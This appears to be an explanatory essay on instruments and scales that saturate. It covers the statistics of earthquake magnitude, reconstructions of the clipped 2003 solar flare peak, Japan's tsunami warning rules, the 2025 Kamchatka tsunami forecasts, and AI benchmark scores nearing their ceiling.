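log₁₀ N = a − b × m

N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more, a reflects how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. With b = 1, earthquakes of at least magnitude 9 are a tenth as common as those of at least magnitude 8. An earthquake known only to have a true magnitude of at least 8 therefore has a 10% chance of reaching 9. Earthquakes in this group exceed 8 by an average of 1 / (b × ln 10), or 0.43 units, and half of them are below 8.3.

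An average excess of 0.43 is larger than it sounds because magnitude is a logarithm. Corral and Serra (2019), in *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution*, explain that the same law becomes a power law for seismic moment. The chance that the moment exceeds x times that of a magnitude 8 is x^(−β), where β is two thirds of b, as *Tohoku earthquake* (2011) states. With β = 2/3, very large earthquakes are rare but contribute so much moment that the average moment is infinite.

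Assuming a largest possible earthquake makes the average finite, but the average then depends heavily on that assumption. The table uses the simplest version, in which the law holds all the way up to the largest size and no earthquake exceeds it.

| Assumed largest magnitude | Chance of reaching 9 | Average excess in magnitude | Average moment, compared with a magnitude 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 7% | 0.39 | 9.5 times |
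| 10 | 9% | 0.41 | 18 times |
| 11 | 9.9% | 0.43 | 61 times |
| None | 10% | 0.43 | No finite value |

The average excess in magnitude hardly changes, but the average moment rises more than sixfold from the first row to the third. The median moment stays just under three times that of a magnitude 8 earthquake in every row.

Seismologists disagree about what the infinite average means. Corral and Serra call the unlimited law unphysical. *General theory of the modified Gutenberg-Richter law for large seismic moments* argues that the law breaks no conservation law. Any real record contains a finite number of earthquakes and a finite total, so its average is finite, but that average can keep growing as the record gets longer.

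Most researchers expect the largest earthquakes to be rarer than the simple law predicts. They often multiply that law by a factor that falls off smoothly around a "corner" magnitude, which Corral and Serra could only narrow down to between 8.6 and 10.2. With β = 2/3, a corner at 8.6 reduces the chance of reaching 9 to about 0.2%, while a corner at 10.2 leaves it at nearly 10%. *The Mean/Max Statistic in Extreme Value Analysis* (2016) rejects a cut-off close to the largest moments on record, which makes the lowest figures less plausible, but the 10% is still better read as an upper estimate.

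A ceiling matters much less for a quantity whose values become rare quickly toward the extremes. Suppose men's heights in a country are normally distributed, with a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm. A doctor whose measuring rod ends at 200 cm can record a taller man only as "200 cm or more". Such men are on average less than 2 cm taller than the rod, and only about one in 600 of them reaches 210 cm. With a higher ceiling, the average excess would be smaller still. For earthquake magnitude, by contrast, the average excess is the same wherever the ceiling lies, and for seismic moment even the median excess grows in proportion to the ceiling.

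### When a capped reading matches the forecast

A forecaster who expects a magnitude 8 and sees a reading near 8 will naturally feel more confident. Bayes' rule shows when this is justified:

odds after the reading = odds before it × (chance of this reading from a magnitude 8 ÷ chance of this reading from a magnitude 9)

If the scale gives the same reading for two earthquakes of different sizes, that reading is equally likely for either one and doesn't change the odds between them. The 7.9 reading in Japan in 2011 was therefore very weak evidence against a magnitude 9, even though it matched expectations.

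A reading at the ceiling seems to confirm the forecast because it rules out smaller earthquakes, but it doesn't change the relative odds of the larger ones. Suppose a forecaster initially gives a magnitude 7 a 60% chance, an 8 a 38% chance and a 9 a 2% chance. A reading at the ceiling eliminates the 7, which raises the chance of an 8 to 95% and the chance of a 9 to 5%. The odds between an 8 and a 9 are 19 to 1 both before and after the reading.

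Real earthquake scales flatten gradually, so a reading near the ceiling is rarely exactly as likely after a magnitude 8 as after a 9. If it were twice as likely after an 8, the odds in favor of an 8 would rise from 19 to 1 to 38 to 1. A second reading from a scale with the same weakness would add little further evidence. A measurement without that ceiling could shift the odds much more. If its result were 20 times as likely after a 9 as after an 8, odds of 19 to 1 would fall to about even.

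### Signs of a ceiling

People often don't know that an instrument or scale has reached its limit. Some patterns in the data can alert them:

- The same high reading keeps recurring. In June 1991 a US weather satellite, GOES-6, recorded five solar flares that the official list gives as X12, a measure of X-ray brightness. Hudson, Cliver and colleagues (2023), in *The greatest GOES soft X-ray flares*, found that all five had saturated the instrument. On the scale then in use, they estimate that the real peaks ran from about X12 to more than X23.
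- Many sensors reach one limit, or one sensor shows its maximum in places where the levels should differ. The 3.6 roentgens per hour at Chernobyl is an example.
- A different kind of measurement disagrees. A tide gauge or a count of blood cells is unlikely to have the same ceiling as a seismic scale or a dosimeter.

These signs can appear without saturation. A broken sensor can also repeat one number, and two kinds of measurement may disagree because they measure different things. *Review of the August 1972 and March 1989 Space Weather Events* (2024) reports that the flare of 28 October 2003 was the largest on record in extreme ultraviolet light, although a flare a week later was much brighter in X-rays. The ultraviolet readings were not saturated, so they show only that a flare's rank depends on the kind of light measured.

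### The solar flare of 4 November 2003

The X-ray flare of 4 November 2003 shows how a second kind of measurement can recover a value above the ceiling. The GOES satellites measure a flare's peak brightness in soft X-rays, which determines its class. An X1 flare peaks at 0.0001 watts per square metre, and the number after the X is proportional to peak brightness, so an X20 flare is twice as bright as an X10.

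The flare began at 19:29 UTC and saturated the GOES-12 sensor from 19:44 to 19:56. The GOES-10 record stayed flat at X18.4 for 13 minutes and 36 seconds. Hudson and colleagues explain that the detectors still responded normally, but the electronics that digitized the signal had run out of range.

Forecasters reported the reading as a minimum. The US Air Force and NOAA's daily report, reproduced in SpaceWeatherLive's *Viewing archive of Tuesday, 4 November 2003* (2003), called the flare "X17(plus)" and noted that the sensor had saturated. NOAA's public bulletin, reprinted in SpaceRef's *Extreme Solar Flare Alert* (2003), put it in the "X20 plus range". The SOHO solar observatory's page *X-whatever Flare! (X 28)* mentions guesses as high as X50. The next day's report, in SpaceWeatherLive's *Viewing archive of Wednesday, 5 November 2003* (2003), gave an estimated peak of X28. ESA's *The biggest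 solar X-ray flare ever is classified as X28* (2003) called that figure official and said there was only a small chance of a slight revision.

Kiplinger and Garcia (2004), in *Soft X-ray Parameters of the Great Flares of Active Region 486*, report that the original estimate ranged from X25 to X31. They reconstructed the missing peak by comparing the flare with others of similar shape from the same region of the Sun, and obtained X30.6.

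Other researchers used the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere. X-rays from a flare knock electrons loose from air molecules, and a stronger flare does this at lower heights. Very-low-frequency radio waves travel long distances by reflecting off the bottom of the ionosphere. When the bottom drops, the waves' path changes and they arrive slightly earlier in their cycle, which a receiver records as a change of phase.

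*Ionosphere gives size of greatest solar flare* (Thomson, Rodger and Dowden, 2004) estimated the flare's peak from phase changes in radio signals sent from Hawaii and the US mainland and recorded at Dunedin, New Zealand. It related the phase to X-ray brightness using GOES readings below saturation, then extended the relationship to the peak, which gave X45, plus or minus 5. *Large solar flares and their ionospheric D region enhancements* (Thomson, Rodger and Clilverd, 2005) reported that the signals' reflecting height had fallen from about 70 km to 53 km, and that the satellites' second X-ray band was also consistent with X45.

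A separate estimate came from two inexpensive radio receivers that staff had set up as a hobby at an observatory's visitor centre in Narrabri, Australia. The receivers picked up radio noise from the galaxy, which fades when a flare makes the ionosphere more opaque. In *X-ray magnitude of the 4 November 2003 solar flare*, Brodrick, Tingay and Wieringa (2005) first tested the method on two other large flares, as if GOES had saturated at 50 to 60% of the peak. They recovered the real peaks to within about 10%. Radio interference hid part of the November peak, so they had to interpolate. They widened the error by another 10% to account for this, according to CSIRO's *Small `scope catches a big bang*. Their best estimate was X40, with a range of X34 to X48.

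The GOES scale changed after these estimates were made. NOAA had been scaling down readings from newer satellites to match older ones, but eventually decided that the unscaled readings were right. *Extreme solar events* (2022) explains that analysts should multiply the earlier values by 1.43. The table applies this correction to each estimate.

| Published | Method | Old scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|---|
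| November 2003 | First estimate from the clipped X-ray record | X28 (X25 to X31) | X40 (X36 to X44) |
| 2004 | Comparison with similar flares | X30.6 | X44 |
| 2004 | Phase of very-low-frequency radio waves | X45 ± 5 | X64 ± 7 |
| 2005 | Fading of radio noise from the galaxy | X40 (X34 to X48) | X57 (X49 to X69) |
| 2023 | Curves fitted on both sides of the gap | X30 | X43 |

The last row is the estimate by Hudson and colleagues. Obridko, Katsova and Sokoloff (2026), in *Cycle Variation in the Occurrence of Great Soft X-ray Solar Flares*, list the flare at X43.2, so this value is in current use. The X45 from the radio data is on a different scale, so the radio estimate is about 50% larger despite the similar numbers.

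The methods therefore still disagree. Hudson and colleagues tested theirs by cutting the tops off ten large flares, mostly at around half of the true peak, and the rebuilt peaks were typically about 10% too low. If the November flare reached X45 on the old scale, GOES-10 saturated at only 41% of the peak. For the one test flare cut that low, the rebuilt peak was 22 to 30% too low, and correcting for an error of that size would raise X30 to between about X39 and X43. This is only one test, but it suggests that rebuilding a clipped curve works less well when more of the peak is missing. The radio methods are also uncertain, because they extend a relationship well beyond the range in which it could be checked against GOES data. Hudson and colleagues also think their value is probably a lower limit, because the edge of the Sun partly hid the flare.

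The saturation probably made little difference to anyone's safety, because NOAA had already reported an "extreme" radio blackout in its bulletin and the cloud of material from the flare was heading mostly away from Earth.

### Whether "at least" justifies unlimited alarm

An official could reasonably object that "at least magnitude 8" sets no upper limit. The phrase is compatible with a 9 or a 10, so someone could always cite it to justify closing every beach on an ocean.

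But the smaller possible values are much more likely than the larger ones. Under the simple Gutenberg–Richter law, 90% of earthquakes above magnitude 8 stay below 9, about 97% stay below 9.5 and 99% stay below 10. A physical limit on earthquake size would make the largest values rarer still. An official who treated every such earthquake as a 9 would overestimate its size at least nine times in ten, although a one-in-ten chance of an event with 32 times the moment of a magnitude 8 may still deserve a response.

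Similarly, Hudson and colleagues estimate that, on the old scale, none of the 12 solar flares that saturated GOES between 1978 and 2003 had a peak much more than twice the ceiling. They also found that a power law fitted to smaller flares predicts too many of the largest ones. On the new scale, it predicts 64 flares of X10 or more and 22 of X30 or more, but the record contains about 37 and four or five. The chance that a flare that reaches X10 will also reach X30 is therefore closer to one in eight than to the one in three implied by the power law.

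The objection is stronger when the loss grows with seismic moment instead of magnitude, because the average loss then depends on a largest size that nobody has measured. Someone could get almost any average by choosing that size. The median and the chance of passing a stated level are safer to use because they depend much less on that choice. But both still require a record of earlier events above the ceiling. Without one, their accuracy depends on a guess about how common such events are.

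## Warning rules that allow for saturation

A warning centre that suspects its first magnitude is too low can wait for a better one or assume the largest earthquake expected in the area. Since 7 March 2013, the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) has made that assumption in its first warning when the fast magnitude looks too low, then corrected the warning with a better magnitude about 15 minutes after the earthquake. JMA makes the first warning cautious because the second may not reach people, as happened in 2011.

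### Japan's rules of March 2013

JMA still aims to issue its first warning within about three minutes. It also still starts from Mj, the fast scale that hardly rises above magnitude 8. The procedure now has five steps:

1. JMA calculates the earthquake's location and Mj.
2. It checks whether Mj might be too low.
3. If so, it assumes the largest fault expected in that area, or a maximum magnitude set in advance, and bases the tsunami forecast on that.
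4. The first warning describes the waves as "Huge" or "High" instead of giving a height in metres.
5. About 15 minutes after the earthquake, JMA updates the warning with heights in metres, using the moment magnitude and measurements of the sea.

If the checks raise no doubt about Mj, the first warning gives metres straight away. JMA has published three examples of these checks:

- **Ground displacement.** Accelerometers record how sharply the ground speeds up and slows down. From this JMA can work out how far the ground moved, including the slow movement that Mj ignores. This is the method that gives 8.8 within 140 seconds for the 2011 earthquake.
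- **Long-period waves.** The height of the slow waves gives a rough moment magnitude.
- **Area of strong shaking.** In 2011 this area was about 700 km long. In the magnitude 8.0 Tokachi earthquake of 2003 it was about 300 km long.

None of these checks relies on the height of the largest fast wave, which is what Mj measures. The area of strong shaking does depend on fast waves, but it can keep growing as a longer stretch of fault breaks, even if the shaking at any one place gets no stronger.

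JMA also reduced the number of forecast heights from eight to five, and it now announces the top of each range.

| Category | Forecast height | Height announced | Word used if the magnitude is in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major Tsunami Warning | Over 10 m | Over 10 m | Huge |
| Major Tsunami Warning | Over 5 m, up to 10 m | 10 m | Huge |
| Major Tsunami Warning | Over 3 m, up to 5 m | 5 m | Huge |
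| Tsunami Warning | Over 1 m, up to 3 m | 3 m | High |
| Tsunami Advisory | 0.2 m to 1 m | 1 m | None |

Rounding up the forecast height helps even if no check detects the saturation. Under these rules, the 6 metres that JMA forecast for Miyagi in 2011 would have become "10 m", even though it was based on a magnitude of only 7.9.

Some residents in 2011 compared a forecast of 3 metres with the height of their seawall and felt safe. The word "Huge" also prevents this comparison, because it gives no height. JMA adds a headline saying that it expects a tsunami as large as the one in 2011, which gives people something to picture. But "Huge" covers everything from just over 3 metres to more than 10, so it is little help to an official who has to choose between two shelters at different heights.

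JMA now also withholds some correct measurements of small waves, because it believes that the report of a 0.2-metre first wave in 2011 led some people to stop evacuating. While a major warning is in force, it replaces any measured height of 1 metre or less with the words "Currently Observing". Under an ordinary warning, it does this for heights below 0.2 metres.

The checks do not cover every kind of tsunami. An undersea landslide can cause a large one with little or no earthquake, and some earthquakes raise much bigger waves than expected for their magnitude. JMA acknowledges that magnitude is a poor guide in both cases and is developing forecasts based on offshore measurements instead.

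### Instruments with a higher ceiling

JMA installed 80 broadband strong-motion seismometers because the update after 15 minutes needs instruments that can record slow waves without clipping, even in a huge earthquake. It also placed three buoys off Tohoku, linked to pressure gauges on the deep seabed, and began to use other organisations' seabed gauges in its forecasts. When an offshore gauge detects a tsunami, JMA now issues a separate bulletin at once. Satellite links and up to 72 hours of emergency power keep the data coming in if land lines or the electricity supply fail.

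US nuclear regulators had chosen a similar remedy after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to have at least two radiation monitors that could measure gamma rays up to 10 million roentgens per hour inside the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. That is about 500 times the usual estimate for the worst places at Chernobyl. The Commission also required extended-range monitors for radioactive gas leaving the plant. It expected operators to use several instruments to cover that range, since one that can measure the release from a severe accident is usually too coarse for normal operation.

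### W-phase and satellite positioning

Before 2008, analysts usually had to wait about 90 minutes for enough slow surface waves to calculate a reliable moment magnitude. *Real-Time Earthquake detection and Fast Source Characterization* (Weinstein, 2025) describes two quicker methods.

The first method uses the W-phase, a slowly oscillating wave that travels several times faster than surface waves. Its speed is between those of the two main kinds of wave that pass through the Earth's interior. Hiroo Kanamori, who devised the moment magnitude scale, and Luis Rivera introduced the method in 2008. Analysts match calculated seismograms to the recorded ones, as they do with surface waves. This gives them the magnitude and the direction and slope of the fault, all of which a tsunami forecast needs. Weinstein says the method takes 5 to 25 minutes and is the main reason the centre can now forecast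 quickly.

Comparing the W-phase result with the fast waves can also reveal a slow earthquake, which shakes the ground weakly but may raise a large tsunami. The centre calculates:

Θ = log₁₀(E / M₀)

Here E is the energy in the fast waves and M₀ is the seismic moment. An unusually low Θ means the fault released little of its energy as fast waves, so any magnitude based on those waves will be too low, even for an earthquake well below magnitude 8.

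The second method uses satellite positioning, the technology behind GPS. A receiver fixed to the ground near the fault records how far the ground has moved. A magnitude 9 earthquake can move the ground by metres without causing the receiver to clip. According to Weinstein, the method takes one to three minutes from when the fault starts to break. Combining the positions with accelerometer data gives a record of both fast and slow movement. In September 2025 the centre was still working to put the method into operation.

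Even a perfect receiver can measure only movement that has already happened. The fault off Sumatra took about eight minutes to break in 2004, so a magnitude calculated after three minutes would have been a minimum, although much closer to the true magnitude than 8.0.

The table compares early magnitudes for three great earthquakes with their final values. The last two rows are for the July 2025 earthquake off Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East.

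| Earthquake | Method | Time | Magnitude | Below the final value by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumatra, 2004 | Earliest waves | 15 minutes | 8.0 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Sumatra, 2004 | Long-period seismograms | 4 hours 26 minutes | 8.9 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Tohoku, 2011 | Mj | 3 minutes | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| Tohoku, 2011 | Displacement from accelerometers, calculated afterwards | 140 seconds | 8.8 | 0.2 |
| Kamchatka, 2025 | First public figure | 9 minutes 39 seconds | 8.0 | 0.8 |
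| Kamchatka, 2025 | W-phase | 51 minutes 40 seconds | 8.7 | 0.1 |

The accelerometer result looks best, but JMA obtained it after the event, when it already knew the magnitude. The W-phase result for Kamchatka is better evidence of what a centre can do during an emergency. It was accurate, but it took twice as long as the upper end of Weinstein's range.

### The Kamchatka earthquake of 29 July 2025

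The fault broke at 23:25 UTC, or 8:25 a.m. on 30 July in Japan. The final magnitude is usually given as 8.8, though *The July 29, 2025 Kamchatka Earthquake, MW 8.9* (Chebrov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2026) puts it slightly higher. According to the *PTWS Post-event Brief* (2025) from UNESCO's oceanographic commission (IOC), it was the largest earthquake in the Pacific since Tohoku.

The centre in Hawaii first estimated the magnitude at 8.0, the same figure it had given for Sumatra 21 years earlier. A magnitude 8.8 earthquake has about 16 times the moment of an 8.0. In *PTWC Response as a PTWS TSP*, the centre's director, McCreery, lists the change from 8.0 to 8.7 to 8.8 among the "notable issues" but does not explain it.

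The most likely cause is the same quick method used in 2004. *Real-time forecasting of the April 11, 2012 Sumatra tsunami* (Wang, Becker and colleagues, 2012) describes how the centre started with Mwp, an estimate from the earliest waves, and then improved its forecasts with W-phase results. The sequence in 2025 fits this pattern. A shortage of data from close to the fault probably contributed. *Rapid characterization of the 2025 Mw 8.8 Kamchatka, Russia earthquake* (US Geological Survey) reports that few such data were publicly available at the time, which made a rapid assessment difficult. Satellite positioning receivers had recorded the displacement, and Chebrov and colleagues later used this data to model the fault's movement, but the centre had no working system for using such records.

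GeoNet's *M8.8 Kamchatka Russia Earthquake and Tsunami* (2025), from New Zealand's earthquake monitoring service, calls a low first magnitude "very common" for such large earthquakes. But the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025) lists "MAGNITUDE 8.0" among the preliminary parameters, much as in 2004, without indicating that the true value was more likely to be higher than lower.

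The advice in the message was more cautious than the number. It said that widespread hazardous waves were possible and could reach Russia and Japan within three hours. It gave no wave heights because the centre had not yet calculated any, so readers had a reason to act and no low figure to compare with the height of a seawall.

JMA did give tsunami heights. Besides warning Japan, it runs an advisory centre that sends tsunami forecasts to other countries around the north-west Pacific. Nishimae (2025), in *NWPTAC Responses to the Earthquake originated 29 July 2025, Off East Coast*, explains that this centre used a magnitude of 8.0 to be consistent with Hawaii and looked up the result in its database of simulated tsunamis. JMA's *Tsunami Bulletin Number 001* (2025) came out 20 minutes after the earthquake, and the second followed 64 minutes later.

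| Place | First bulletin, 23:45 UTC (8.0, database) | Second bulletin, 00:49 UTC (8.7, database) | Third bulletin, 01:19 UTC (8.7, new simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petropavlovsk-Kamchatsky, Russia | 5–10 m | Over 10 m | Over 10 m |
| Severo-Kurilsk, Russia | 0.3–1 m | 1–3 m | 5–10 m |
| Ust-Kamchatsk, Russia | 0.3–1 m | 1–3 m | 3–5 m |
| Kieta, Papua New Guinea | Not listed | 1–3 m | 3–5 m |
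| Guam | Not listed | 0.3–1 m | 1–3 m |

The first bulletin listed only five places, the second 32 and the third 45. Under its rules for Japan's own coast, JMA would have described the expected wave heights in words instead of metres if it suspected that a magnitude near 8 was too low. In its international bulletin, JMA cautioned generally that waves might be higher than estimated, particularly near the epicentre, but still printed "0.3-1M" beside the name of a town that the tsunami then flooded.

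That town was Severo-Kurilsk, on an island south of Kamchatka. Eos (2025), the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, cites a Russian news agency's report of waves of more than 3 metres there, at least three times the maximum height in the first forecast. The National Weather Service also cites a Russian report of water splashing up to 19 metres at Baikovo, elsewhere in the northern Kuril Islands. That figure is the height the water reached on land, so it isn't directly comparable with a forecast of wave height at the coast.

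The low magnitude explains only part of the error at Severo-Kurilsk. Between the second and third bulletins, the magnitude stayed at 8.7, but the forecast rose from 1–3 metres to 5–10 because a new simulation based on the actual earthquake replaced a stored one. Weinstein's slides show the fault breaking from north to south, towards the town. In the third bulletin, JMA also changed the tsunami's forecast arrival time at Severo-Kurilsk to the time of the earthquake, which suggests that the new simulation had the seabed moving right beside the town. The direction of the break had also misled forecasters in 2004.

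The corrections may also have come too late for Severo-Kurilsk. JMA's first bulletin gave an estimated arrival time of 23:58 there, while the centre in Hawaii estimated 01:10. The second bulletin came 51 minutes after the earlier estimate and 21 minutes before the later one. The third came after both.

Severo-Kurilsk did not depend on these forecasts. IOC reports that Russia issued its own warning, and *Huge quake off Russia sparks Pacific tsunami warnings* (2025), an Agence France-Presse report published by Prothom Alo, says the authorities evacuated the town's population of about 2,000. Early reports mentioned injuries in Russia but no deaths. A more accurate first magnitude estimate would have improved the bulletin, but there is no sign that it would have changed what people in the town did.

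Some countries farther away took the magnitude of 8.0 as a reason to do nothing yet. The Philippine seismology institute's *Tsunami Information No. 1* (PHIVOLCS, 2025), issued 17 minutes after the earthquake, announced "NO TSUNAMI THREAT" and "No action required". The institute later forecast waves of up to 1 metre and urged people on the eastern coast to move inland. GeoNet was not concerned about New Zealand at magnitude 8.0 either, though the third message from Hawaii forecast waves of 0.3 to 1 metre there. These mistakes probably did little harm because the Philippines expected its first waves almost six hours after the earthquake. A distant country can wait for the W-phase result, as long as its first announcement doesn't tell people that the danger is over.

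### What Japan's coast was told

Japan's own coast also received a low forecast first. The times below are Japanese, and come from the bulletins and news reports.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:25 | The earthquake occurs |
| 08:37 | JMA issues an advisory for waves of up to 1 m, based on magnitude 8.0 |
| 09:16 | The centre in Hawaii raises the magnitude to 8.7 |
| 09:40 | JMA upgrades more than half of the advisory area to a warning for waves of up to 3 m |
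| 10:00 to 11:30 | JMA expects the first waves |
| That evening | JMA reduces all warnings to advisories |
| 16:30 on 31 July | JMA lifts the last advisories |

Việt Nam News' *Japan Meteorological Agency downgraded all tsunami warnings to advisories* (2025) reports that the warnings covered 13 prefectures, from Hokkaido to Wakayama. The highest wave in Japan, according to Eos, was 1.3 metres, at Kuji in the north of the main island. This exceeded the first forecast and fell within the range for a 3-metre warning, so JMA was right to upgrade Kuji. JMA issued the upgrade 75 minutes after the earthquake, about 20 minutes before it expected the first waves anywhere in Japan. A correct magnitude at 08:37 would have given people another hour to leave.

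JMA did not use "Huge" or "High" that morning, even though the first magnitude was close to the level at which its rules call for suspicion, probably because the earthquake was so far away. The checks were designed for strong shaking recorded in Japan, but the Kamchatka earthquake reached only 2 on the Japanese intensity scale of 0 to 7, according to *On the Earthquake near the Kamchatka Peninsula* (2025), a Japanese-language press release from the Osaka Regional Headquarters. JMA instead used a low magnitude supplied by a centre in Hawaii, so its rule for nearby earthquakes was of little use.

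"Huge" had not been used before then either. Only a major warning can include the word, and JMA's first major warning since 2011, issued after the magnitude 7.6 Noto Peninsula earthquake of 1 January 2024, gave the expected height as 5 metres. Japanese residents therefore still had no experience of a real "Huge" warning in July 2025, and whether it would persuade more people to leave than "10 m" was still a matter of judgement.

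JMA has applied the rule on small waves. A table of measurements from 14:59 in the Osaka press release shows "observing" instead of a height for the city of Wakayama, where the tsunami had arrived almost two hours earlier. Nearby stations had measured 0.2 to 0.3 metres at most. As JMA intended, residents could not tell from the word that the waves so far were small.

### The cost of a warning that is too high

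Evacuation is itself disruptive. *Tsunami Warning Across Japan... Kamchatka 8.7 Earthquake, 1.9 Million Evacuated 'High Alert'* (Kim, 2025) reports evacuation orders for more than 1.9 million people, though not everyone ordered to leave necessarily did. Railways suspended some coastal lines, and workers left the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

The Nation's *Tsunamis observed in Japan after Kamchatka Quake* reports that a 58-year-old woman died when her car fell off a cliff in Kumano at about 10:10, half an hour after the upgrade. She had contacted her family shortly before to suggest that they evacuate to higher ground. The police had not established the cause, but she may well have been driving because of the warning. Another woman was slightly injured while evacuating in Hokkaido.

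These costs did not come from assuming a maximum magnitude, since JMA was using 8.7, which was slightly too low. Tsunami heights are hard to forecast even when the magnitude is nearly right, partly because a fault does not send its energy equally in all directions, according to an earthquake scientist cited in Scientific American's *Why the Russian Earthquake Didn’t Cause a Huge Tsunami*. The centre in Hawaii forecast 1 to 3 metres for Hawaii, where the highest gauge reading was 1.74 metres. But it said waves of more than 3 metres were possible in Ecuador, where IOC reports readings of just over 1 metre. Assuming a larger earthquake would have made forecasts like the one for Ecuador worse.

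A geologist quoted in the British Geological Survey's *Kamchatka earthquake highlights the advances in tsunami early warning systems* credits the evacuation of millions with keeping the impact small. This is plausible for Severo-Kurilsk, but less so for places like Wakayama, where the waves were so low that most people would have been safe if they had stayed off the beach.

Lost trust is harder to measure than evacuations or injuries. The best evidence comes from survivors of the 2011 tsunami who ignored the loudspeakers because the 2010 tsunami from Chile had been much smaller than forecast. Residents of Wakayama could draw the same conclusion from the 2025 tsunami. Severo-Kurilsk still evacuated after the great Kamchatka earthquake, although warning centres had issued threat messages for a magnitude 7.4 earthquake off Kamchatka only ten days before. But its residents had just felt violent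 shaking, so their response is weak evidence of how people respond to a warning about a distant earthquake.

Whether a high first warning is worthwhile depends on the chance of a great earthquake and on the two possible losses. Let p be the chance that an apparent magnitude 8 is really a 9, L the harm that a high warning would prevent if it is, and C the harm of a needless high warning, including any loss of trust. The high warning does more good than harm on average if:

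p × L > (1 − p) × C

If p is 10%, the upper estimate from the simple earthquake law, L must be more than nine times C. If p is 0.2%, the lowest estimate discussed earlier, L must be about 500 times C. Many people would accept the first ratio for a tsunami that could kill thousands, but the second is much harder to justify if each needless warning makes the next less effective.

The checks make high warnings easier to justify because JMA issues one only when other evidence points to a great earthquake. Suppose a check raises the alarm for 90% of magnitude 9 earthquakes and 5% of magnitude 8s. An alarm is 18 times as likely after a magnitude 9 as after a magnitude 8, so it would raise a 10% chance of a magnitude 9 to 67%. A high warning would then be worthwhile if a correct one prevented more than half as much harm as a needless one causes. These percentages are invented, and JMA has seen too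 few great earthquakes to measure the real ones.

The update after 15 minutes also reduces the harm from a mistaken warning, because most people will not have been away from home for long. Some people will miss the update, but if it lowers the warning from "Huge" to "3 m", they will only stay on a hill longer than necessary. In 2011, people who had heard "3 m" and missed the increase to "10 m or more" risked drowning.

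## AI benchmarks that reach their ceiling

The top score on a difficult AI benchmark can now rise from near zero to near the maximum in little more than a year. In July 2025 the leading model solved about 6% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In September 2026 another model solved 97.6% of a corrected version. Scores this close to the ceiling hide how much better the newest models are. They can also overstate a model's ability, because it may have seen the questions during training.

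### How researchers build and score a benchmark

Researchers collect tasks, decide what counts as a correct result, and write a program that marks each attempt. The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved.

FrontierMath is a benchmark from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Mathematicians wrote its several hundred original problems, the hardest of which are in Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns the answer. A correct answer earns one point, and there is no partial credit for good reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

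SWE-bench Verified tests programming. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task is based on a problem that was reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and that a programmer later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It passes the task only if the changed code passes every hidden test, and these tests check that the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else.

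The conditions of a test can also hold a score down. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch raised the limit on how much text models could use per FrontierMath problem tenfold, because models were increasingly running out. In February 2026 Epoch improved the tools and limits for SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the same models then performed significantly better.

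### Why scores bunch near the top

Exam designers use a branch of statistics called item response theory to compare pupils and questions. In its simplest form, the chance of solving a task depends on how far the solver's ability exceeds the task's difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If all the tasks in a benchmark are equally difficult, this is also the expected score.

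| Ability minus difficulty | Expected score | Gain from the last unit of ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points |
| 4 | 98% | 3 points |
| 5 | 99% | 1 point |

An improvement in ability that raises a score from 50% to 73% would raise a score of 95% only to 98%. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so scores rise over a wider range of ability, but the gains still shrink as scores approach 100%.

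Small gains are harder to distinguish from chance. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, the gap between 50% and 73% is about three and a half times the standard error, the usual measure of how much chance affects a result. But the gap between 95% and 98% is only slightly larger than the standard error, so it could easily go undetected in a single run.

Scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of science questions, are bunched near the ceiling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores between 92.6% and 96.0% for six models from three companies. Five of those models range from 21.4% to 64.6% on a newer science benchmark, Terminal-Bench Science. The two benchmarks test different skills, but anyone who looked only at GPQA Diamond would think the models were nearly equal.

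### When correct answers count as wrong

A benchmark's real ceiling is below 100% if some of its tasks reject correct answers:

real ceiling = 100% − share of tasks that reject correct answers

If 20 of a benchmark's 100 answer keys are wrong, a perfect solver scores 80%. A model that scores 78% seems to have about a fifth of the benchmark left to solve, but it has already solved 78 of the 80 tasks with correct keys.

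One of FrontierMath's public sample problems was printed with a mistake, and its expected answer was for the question the author had meant to ask. Epoch found in January 2026 that several models had been giving the right answer to the question as printed.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They define a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the best models from one another. This requires that the top models' scores be statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that seems attainable. If the scores are indistinguishable but low, they call the benchmark stagnated, because the scores of better models may spread out again later.

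Their index runs from 0 to 1. They calculate it in three steps from the highest score, s₁, the fifth-highest, s₅, and the number of tasks, n:

1. Estimate the noise: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]
2. Divide the gap between the scores by the noise: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
3. Convert the result to an index: S = e^(−R²)

On a benchmark with 400 tasks, the best model might score 95% and the fifth-best 92%. Dividing this 3-point gap by the noise of 7.8 points gives an R of 0.39. The index is then 0.86, which the researchers class as high. A gap much larger than the noise would bring the index close to 0.

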